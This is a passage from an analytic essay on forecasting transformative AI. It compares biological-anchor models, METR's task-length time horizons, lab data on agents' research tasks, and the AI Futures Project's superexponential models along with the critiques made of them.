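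Between June and October of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, about some of the same trends. Rose Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and got a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of prices and spending indicated that some of these answers were already wrong. They were generally too cautious, more so than Cotra's own inputs, even though the superforecasters had answered two years after her and about an earlier date.

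### Adding AI's help with research

Cotra assumed that algorithms and hardware would improve at a steady pace until transformative AI arrived. But AI that can do part of a researcher's job should speed up that progress before then. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model included this feedback.

Davidson kept Cotra's way of estimating the final requirement. He then split the work of improving software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute AI would need to automate a given share of them. By his central estimate, going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes a hundredfold increase in effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes a further 10,000-fold increase. He based this gap on seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with the size of their brains.

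As AI automates more tasks, more research gets done, but each further improvement is also harder to find. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. In a simple version, software efficiency *S* grows each year at a rate proportional to

*R*^*λ* ÷ *S*^*β*

where *R* is research effort, *λ* describes how much extra effort helps, and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. If people do the research, *R* rises only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, *R* can rise in step with *S*, and the growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(*λ* − *β*). Progress speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows down if it's smaller. Davidson's full model also includes the computation that researchers need for experiments, which can hold progress back however many AI researchers there are.

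With Davidson's settings, the model gave a date of about 2040, roughly ten years earlier than Cotra's. Epoch AI later built a similar model called GATE, which gives 2034 with median inputs. GATE also calculates how much investors would choose to spend on AI. Davidson had left out investors' incentives, which he considered a significant weakness of his report.

### Which inputs were wrong

By early 2026, even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten that February, Scott Alexander asked what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast. He thought she had been right about the hard parts, since AI had improved mainly because companies built giant data centres, and effective compute had turned out to be a sensible measure of progress. Yet her date seemed about twenty years too late.

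Alexander used a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with data from Epoch AI. The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 200%.

| Yearly growth | Cotra's trends after 2025 | Epoch's figures, from Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 1.9x | 3.6x |
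| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 2.5x | 10.7x |

Alexander says that Cotra came close on spending and prices, and blames the error almost entirely on algorithms. This seems fair up to 2025. Her forecast of a billion-dollar training run was within a factor of three of the $400 million that Epoch estimates OpenAI spent on training GPT-4.5. But she expected growth to slow after that, and she ignored the possibility that companies could train each model for longer. Measured in doublings per year, algorithms account for only slightly more than half of the gap between 2.5x and 10.7x.

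If the medium-horizon anchor's requirement stays at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP but growth is 10.7x a year from 2025, an AI project reaches it in under eight years instead of 20, which moves the date from 2045 to about 2032. This removes most of the twenty-year error without any new information about the brain. Growth might not stay this fast for that long, because companies would soon have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a single generation of models.

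Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mostly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each one was as accurate as AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep learning boom. The newest model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this halving time to two or three years, because researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark but not for an AI that nobody has built yet.

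Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the obvious improvements. Matching AlexNet had become easy, while frontier companies work on hard tasks. Cotra's adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction, but it explains only about 30% of her error on algorithms. If she had used the AlexNet study's rate without adjusting it, her estimate would still have been less than half of Epoch's, in doublings per year.

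She had warned readers that she'd spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She thought her estimates of hardware prices were the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", but they held up quite well.

Another possible explanation, suggested by a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, is that social pressure more or less determined the answer, and that Cotra would have offset a higher figure for algorithmic progress by adjusting something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to choose the figure because almost no other data on algorithmic progress had existed in 2020. The commenter pointed out that in 2022 she had shortened her timelines through about five other changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. This shows that the model had enough loosely constrained inputs to produce a different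 date, but it isn't evidence that Cotra adjusted them to reach a respectable one.

*Takeoff speeds update* puts Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, with effective compute growing 12-fold a year. That change alone moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. A second change, to the compute that full automation requires, has a larger effect. *Takeoff speeds update* estimates that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and uses Davidson's gap to calculate how much more effective compute full automation would take. This lowers the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, and the two changes together move the date to late 2028.

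The second change replaces the brain-based estimate with a guess about what current AI can do. The author concedes that 2.5% is hard to ground in data and gives a range of 1% to 10%. The aggressive scenario, which starts from 10%, put full automation in 2026, which has not happened.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, starting with Moravec in 1988. He agreed that people would build AGI eventually, but argued that knowing the brain's computation helps very little in predicting when.

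Yudkowsky argued that a machine needn't use computation the way a brain does. Multiplying two large numbers takes a person perhaps a minute, or around 10¹⁷ FLOP by Cotra's estimate of the brain, while a computer can do it in a single operation. He argued that the computation AGI needs depends on how well its designers understand what they are building, which changes over time. He also pointed out that Cotra's proposal called for about ten trillion times as much computation as earlier estimates that were also based on the human brain.

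He also thought her dates were too late. He gave few numbers, but he had once offered, not entirely seriously, the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, had already defended the method in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. He argued that if training a huge network by brute force would eventually produce transformative AI, then the year when someone can afford to do so is a rough upper limit on when it will arrive, since a cleverer method could only make it arrive sooner.

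Cotra had given some evidence for such a limit. AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than she thought all animal brains performed in one second of evolutionary history. If AI training were as inefficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as a tiny jellyfish, but it was more capable than that. Matching evolution's total computation would therefore probably be more than enough for AGI.

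Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded by the idea of an upper limit, which he discussed in his essay. If better methods will predictably arrive before brute force becomes affordable, a distribution centred on 2050 is too late as a forecast, and the upper limit can't be used to work out how much too late.

The evidence since then supports him on this point. The biggest error was about how fast better algorithms would reduce the need for computation, and no fact about the brain could have corrected it. The upper limit has held up in that most forecasters now expect AGI before 2050. But Cotra also gave 2050 as her median, and anyone who planned around that date expected much more time than they now seem to have.

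Yudkowsky's claim that the method gives almost no information about timing seems too strong, though. Extrapolating the growth of effective compute was a good way to predict that AI would improve quickly, and with better growth rates Cotra's model would have given dates close to those many forecasters now give. Her thresholds may not be far off either. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold every year since then, the leading models of 2026 are at about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. That would put them past the median of the lifetime anchor, though they are not AGI, and within a factor of 100 of the median of the short-horizon anchor. Alexander thinks this fits how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but that is an impression, and only an actual AGI could show which anchor, if any, was right.

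### The record of brain-based forecasts

The AI Futures Project thinks this line of forecasts has a "surprisingly good track record". It thinks the predictions of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg in particular hold up well against what their contemporaries would probably have said.

Moravec's 2010 is the only central date in this family of forecasts that has passed, and it was wrong. His second date, 2040, now looks too late to many forecasters, as do Cotra's 2050 and Davidson's 2040. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates, in the late 2020s, could still turn out to be right.

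There is also a selection problem, because people remember Kurzweil and Legg partly for dates that now look plausible. If twenty people in 2000 had each picked a year at random between 2010 and 2100, one of them would probably have landed in the late 2020s and might be famous today for their foresight. Measuring how well the method works would require a list of everyone who had used it by 2000 and the dates they predicted, including the people nobody quotes any more. The AI Futures Project's comparison relies instead on a guess about what others would have said.

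Even if AGI arrives in 2028, it won't be clear that the method is reliable. Kurzweil and Legg matched the brain's running speed and left out training, which accounts for most of the computation in Cotra's calculation. Cotra took much more into account, but her date now looks worse than theirs. A forecaster who leaves out a large part of the computation and also underestimates how much companies will spend may still get the date about right, because the two mistakes may roughly cancel. Cotra's anchors also lead to dates from the late 2020s to the 2060s or later, so at least one of them will probably look right whenever AGI arrives.

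The record does support the narrower claim that growth in computing power was a useful sign of progress to follow. Most of the other signs that forecasters could have followed in 2000, such as the number of rules in an expert system, would have been little help in predicting the next 25 years. The AI Futures Project still includes training computation in its model, but it bases the threshold on benchmark trends instead of the brain. In most of its simulations, better software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI.

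## Extending METR's trend in task length

Computing power is only an indirect sign of what AI can do, so many forecasters prefer to extend a trend in AI performance. Since 2025, they have most often used METR's time horizon, which measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The AI usually finishes several times faster. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledged the measure's flaws but still considered it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

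### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The longest task takes about 30 hours.

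METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to work as fast as they could. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR usually takes a task's length to be the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary mean. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no human attempts.

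Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Software scored the attempts, and METR counted each one as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards 0% as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half), and *β* is how steeply that chance falls with length. The 80% horizon, where the chance is 80%, is *h* ÷ 4^(1/*β*). In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour one.

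The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely in how hard they are for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, and the fitted doubling time is 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

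### Which doubling time

The same method gives different estimates on a different set of tasks. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, version 1.1 | Confidence interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
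| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% although the model hadn't changed, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. Estimates for older models fell while those for newer ones rose, so the recent trend became steeper. The choice of starting date makes an even bigger difference. The last column below shows how long a 16-hour horizon would take to grow to 2,000 hours, or one work-year, at the version 1.1 rate.

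| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 45 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 30 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 20 months |

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would explain some of the speedup. But the trend also gets faster on the original tasks, so the new tasks can't explain all of it.

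A later starting date leaves fewer models to fit. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025 and had little confidence in their trend. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. By January 2026, with a few more models, METR's trend line for the whole period since 2024 gave a doubling time of 109 days on the original tasks, shorter than either of his estimates.

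METR posted a correction on 3 March 2026 to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements. It had made a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted curves from becoming too steep. Another METR post that month, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, estimates the effect at up to 20% for recent models, so the newest values in the January table are probably somewhat too high. This matters little for forecasts, because at a doubling time of four months, a 20% cut delays the forecast date for reaching any threshold by less than six weeks.

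In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra looks back on her January 2026 forecast, which had a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, the new figure is at about her 80th percentile.

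### From a horizon to a date

METR's highest figure before that update was at least 16 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that it tested in March 2026. Starting from 16 hours in that month, the formula for exponential growth gives these waits:

| Horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
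| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| 100 work-years | 13.6 | 54 months (September 2030) | 95 months (February 2034) |

The November figure fits the faster column better. GPT-6 Astra came out six months after the March test. Starting from the 16 hours measured in March, six months of growth would give 45 hours if task length doubled every four months, or 29 hours if it doubled every seven. This is only a rough check, since the 16 hours was a lower bound and the March and November figures come from different sets of tasks.

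The rows cover the range of horizons that Kokotajlo considered possible for Automated Coder in December 2025, although his were 80% horizons. Going from the first row to the last adds about three and a half years at the faster pace and six at the slower one. Requiring 80% success adds two doublings to every row, or eight months at the faster pace, because Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A superexponential curve, like the one in the AI Futures Project's models, would shorten all the waits.

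Kwa and colleagues chose to extrapolate to a one-month horizon. They cited Richard Ngo's argument that an AI that outperformed most knowledgeable people given a month for any task would be better than people at founding startups or making scientific discoveries. They also observed that a new employee starts to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as a person does. Both arguments are reasonable for a general AI, but METR measures horizons on software and research tasks, so AI could reach a one-month horizon on those tasks well before it can do a month of most other work.

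Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for when AI would reach a one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. If the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025 continued, the most likely year was 2027. Their intervals covered only noise in the data, and they said most of their uncertainty came from whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work.

The longest thresholds are also hard to interpret. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. But a software project that takes 100 work-years is also shared among many people, and consists of smaller jobs and the work of coordinating them. If AI could do both, it might not need a 100-year horizon to complete the project.

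METR also could not easily test an AI on tasks that take a person a work-year. One person's attempt at such a task would take 2,000 hours, about four-fifths of the total time people spent attempting tasks for the original paper.

### Too few long tasks

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. Version 1.1 of its task suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the other 26.

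Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is 3.6 doublings wide, which is more than a year of progress at a four-month doubling time. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Timothy Lee (2026) quotes him in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

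After testing Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June it got three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said they were not robust. The November update was meant to help by adding longer tasks, though timing people on longer tasks is also harder.

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single model's horizon. If the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the doubling time will stay about the same as long as the error is proportionally similar at all task lengths. If METR's estimates were right for one-hour tasks but double the true length for 16-hour tasks, recent models would appear to have improved faster than they had.

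When the researchers applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with estimated human times, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. One likely reason is that annotators underestimated the times for the easiest problems, which made the older models' horizons too short and the trend too steep. Most of METR's long tasks also have estimated times, so part of the recent speedup could come from errors in those estimates.

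### Whose working time?

The people METR timed hadn't seen the projects before. METR says a two-hour task in its collection would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours, and that someone familiar with the work would probably be faster.

In an experiment on problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI performed about as well as its horizon predicted when the researchers measured task length by the contractors' times, and worse than predicted when they used the maintainers' times. On those ratios, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to between 53 minutes and about three hours of work by an expert who knows the project. A forecaster predicting when AI could replace such experts would need to add 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months at a four-month doubling time.

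Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. The task times may also be skewed by a selection effect. For tasks longer than a minute, METR used the times of successful human attempts, and only about half of the attempts succeeded. If the people who failed would have needed longer, the measured lengths are too short. This error would be in the opposite direction to the one from unfamiliarity, and no one knows its size.

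### Success half the time

An employee who fails half the time is not much use in most jobs. Gary Marcus raised this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, when the result for Claude Mythos Preview caused a small panic online. He points out that models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks if one requires 80% or 95% success.

How much progress a new model appears to make can depend on whether the 50% or the 80% horizon is used. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came three months later, the 50% horizon doubled but the 80% horizon barely changed. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

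METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. It can't check this for 99% without many more very short tasks. If the logistic curve still held at 99%, and the 80% horizon were a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% one. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about five minutes or less. The 99% horizon would need 7.7 doublings to reach 16 hours, which would take two and a half years at the faster pace.

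Whether a forecaster should wait for a 99% success rate depends on the job. If people or other software can easily check the result, an agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful, because a company can rerun it when it fails. If mistakes are hard to notice, even an 80% success rate may be too low.

### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria because software has to score the attempts. Witkin lists other differences from real work, which METR had already described. The tasks don't involve cooperating or competing with others, rarely require care with a limited budget, and seldom punish a single mistake.

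Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or an environment that changed during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. However, even the messier tasks were tidy enough to be scored automatically.

In follow-up work, METR found that success rates dropped substantially when it judged the AI's work as a whole instead of using an automatic test. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields but quite different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

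The November update included work that requires judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research, so a one-week horizon evidently doesn't mean that AI can do every week of a researcher's job.

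### Ramez Naam's comparison with real research work

AI companies now publish some data on how their agents do on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents complete on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but only for one period. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used both companies' data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment, because some researchers may have given the agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and some of the agents' tools may have failed.

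He compared these figures with the horizons he would expect METR to find. METR hadn't measured all the models involved, so he estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a gain of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their real figures.

A gap of this size would matter little for a forecast if it stayed constant. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time, and Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon makes up such differences. His more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

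OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. Suppose METR's logistic curve passes through the two success rates for each month, with the tasks placed at the geometric middle of each range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. This gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

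The 80% horizon barely changed, which supports Naam, but the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. In March the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, and by October it was an eighth. The agents had improved a lot on long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% values are less certain than the 50% values because they lie well outside the two ranges used to estimate them.

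### Do the task definitions match?

The best reply to Naam is that OpenAI and METR measure different things. OpenAI's times are estimates of the human work each task would require. If the estimates assume people who know the company's code, they would be much shorter than METR's times for the same work. Naam says this difference could be as much as tenfold, which is too little to explain a factor of 33 or 41.

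At 50% success, however, a working week is about 18 times OpenAI's October value of 2 hours 13 minutes. Contractors in METR's experiment took up to 18 times as long as maintainers, so the difference between the two groups could in principle explain the whole gap, but only at the very top of the measured range. At 80% success, something else must also contribute.

One possible explanation is that METR and OpenAI count success differently. METR gives the agent complete instructions and checks the result automatically. OpenAI counts tasks that agents finish without human intervention, and a researcher might step in because the request was vague or the agent was slow. In September, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed intervention, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. The agents might eventually have completed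 some of those tasks alone.

Failures of this kind have little to do with the length of a task, so they lower the 80% horizon most. If one request in ten is impossible as written, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted for such cases and found that his conclusions hardly changed. Other evidence suggests that many failures come from weaknesses in the agents themselves. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need a lot of correction. An automatic test might miss some of those mistakes, in which case METR's horizons would be too long.

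Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Monitoring may take a person hours without being hard, so length is a poorer guide to difficulty for OpenAI's tasks than for METR's. A change in the mix of tasks could also change the average success rate even if the agents stayed the same.

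Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as the agents improve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these changes may explain part of the rise in success. They could also hide some improvement, if researchers give better agents harder tasks of the same length. METR avoids this problem by giving each new model the same tasks, at least until it revises the collection.

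Naam is right that METR's horizon greatly overstates how long a task one can hand to an agent in a real AI company. METR similarly warns in its FAQ that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work. Naam's claim about growth is less well supported. OpenAI's series covers less than a year, and the company changed its method between the September and November reports. METR's 80% horizon also stalled at 25 to 27 minutes in late 2025, before reaching about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview.

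If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a work-month in spring 2029, two years later than on METR's trend, but if the 80% horizon keeps doubling every 19 months, it won't reach one until about 2041. Timing contractors on a sample of OpenAI's tasks would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in human times, but finding out which growth rate forecasts better would take more months of data.

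## The AI 2027 and AI Futures models

Simply extending METR's trend assumes its slope will stay the same. But AI may start to speed up AI research, and each doubling of the horizon may get easier once an AI can handle long projects. The AI Futures Project has built two models that include both effects. It published the first in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, and replaced it that December with the AI Futures Model.

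### The April 2025 model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as a leading AI company's best engineer, and is efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. The group's current milestone, an Automated Coder, doesn't have to be nearly as fast or as efficient.

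The simpler of their two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland used these inputs:

| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present 80% horizon | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | Judgement, from measured trends of 2.5, 3.5 and 7 months |
| Required horizon | 10 years | Guess, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years |
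| Shape of the curve | 45% exponential, 45% superexponential, 10% slower than exponential | Guess |
| Extra time to make the coder fast and cheap | 4 months | Past price trends, adjusted by judgement |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months | Guess |
| AI's present speedup of research on algorithms | 1.1x | Guess |
| The same speedup once a superhuman coder exists | 8.5x | Guess, with an 80% range from 2.5x to 40x |

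The 15-minute figure is the only measurement the model used unadjusted. Lifland first guessed that AI would need a horizon of six months on real work. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people METR timed were slower than a company's own experts. Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

To allow for uncertainty, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input from the range the forecaster gave, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that reach the milestone by a given date is the forecast probability. Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039. The width of that range depends mostly on how wide he made the input ranges.

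Lifland put more weight on their other method. It estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for seven gaps between the benchmark and the real job, such as handling large codebases. His central estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Estimates by forecasters from the company FutureSearch add up to 75 months. For the gap between work with and without automatic feedback, Lifland guessed three ranges, had the AI model o3-mini combine them into 0.8 to 45 months, and kept that range because it seemed roughly right. The method gave him a median of December 2028 and gave FutureSearch's forecasters a median of 2032.

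### Superexponential growth

Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. The doublings then take 4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on, and the time for *n* of them is

4 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) ÷ 0.1 months.

As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite. The table starts from an 80% horizon of four hours, about what METR found for Claude Mythos Preview.

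| Horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 22 months | 17 months |
| One work-year | 36 months | 24 months |
| 100 work-years | 62 months | 32 months |
| Infinite | never | 40 months |

On the superexponential curve, raising the threshold from one work-year to 100 delays the date by only eight months. The percentage by which the doubling time shrinks with each doubling matters much more. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 80 months, and at 20%, after 20 months. In the first version of the April model, every superexponential run used exactly 10%.

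The model also assumed that AI's help would speed up research. It attributed half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computation, and AI sped up only the first half. An 8.5-fold speedup of work on algorithms therefore made overall progress 4.75 times as fast. A rough calculation with Lifland's central values shows how much the two kinds of acceleration contributed:

| | Superexponential | Exponential |
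|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a ten-year horizon | 37 months | 73 months |
| After adjusting for cost, speed and companies' lead | 40 months | 76 months |
| With AI's help on research | 21 months | 40 months |
| Date the group published | January 2027 | September 2028 |

The same starting horizon, doubling time and threshold would give a date in the summer of 2031 without either kind of acceleration. Assuming both made the date four and a half years earlier.

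### titotal's critique and Lifland's reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the model and its code and concluded that its basic structure was hard to justify. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Later that year Lifland and his colleagues published a full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in which they admitted several errors but defended the superexponential curve.

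titotal's main objection was to that curve. Many curves grow faster than an exponential, and the group had given little reason for choosing one that becomes infinite within a few years. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one was infinite and the other had only reached a few months.

Lifland agreed that past data couldn't settle the matter and relied on two conceptual arguments. The first is that people will eventually build an AI that beats humans at coding tasks of every length. Its horizon would be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. METR had made the same point in its original paper. The second is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing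 up work and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should be easier. He concluded that 45% had been too low a probability for superexponential growth.

titotal thought an infinite horizon was unreasonable, since a person with unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. Lifland answered that a task's length is simply how long people take to do it, so the AI only needs to succeed at whatever people can do. He seems right about the definition. But his first argument shows only that the curve must eventually bend upwards, and it could do so long after AI has automated coding.

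The second argument is more informative about timing, but it is hard to quantify. Lifland tried to do so from his own programming experience. His estimates implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the one before when he compared tasks lasting hours with tasks lasting weeks, and 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 57 months at 7% and after 13 months at 30%. He chose 8% for the new model, partly because 30% fitted past data badly, and said he remained highly uncertain.

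The April forecast also argued, in a footnote, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that the shorter delay made progress look faster than it was, because the models' release dates were closer together than their completion dates. Lifland accepted this and withdrew the argument.

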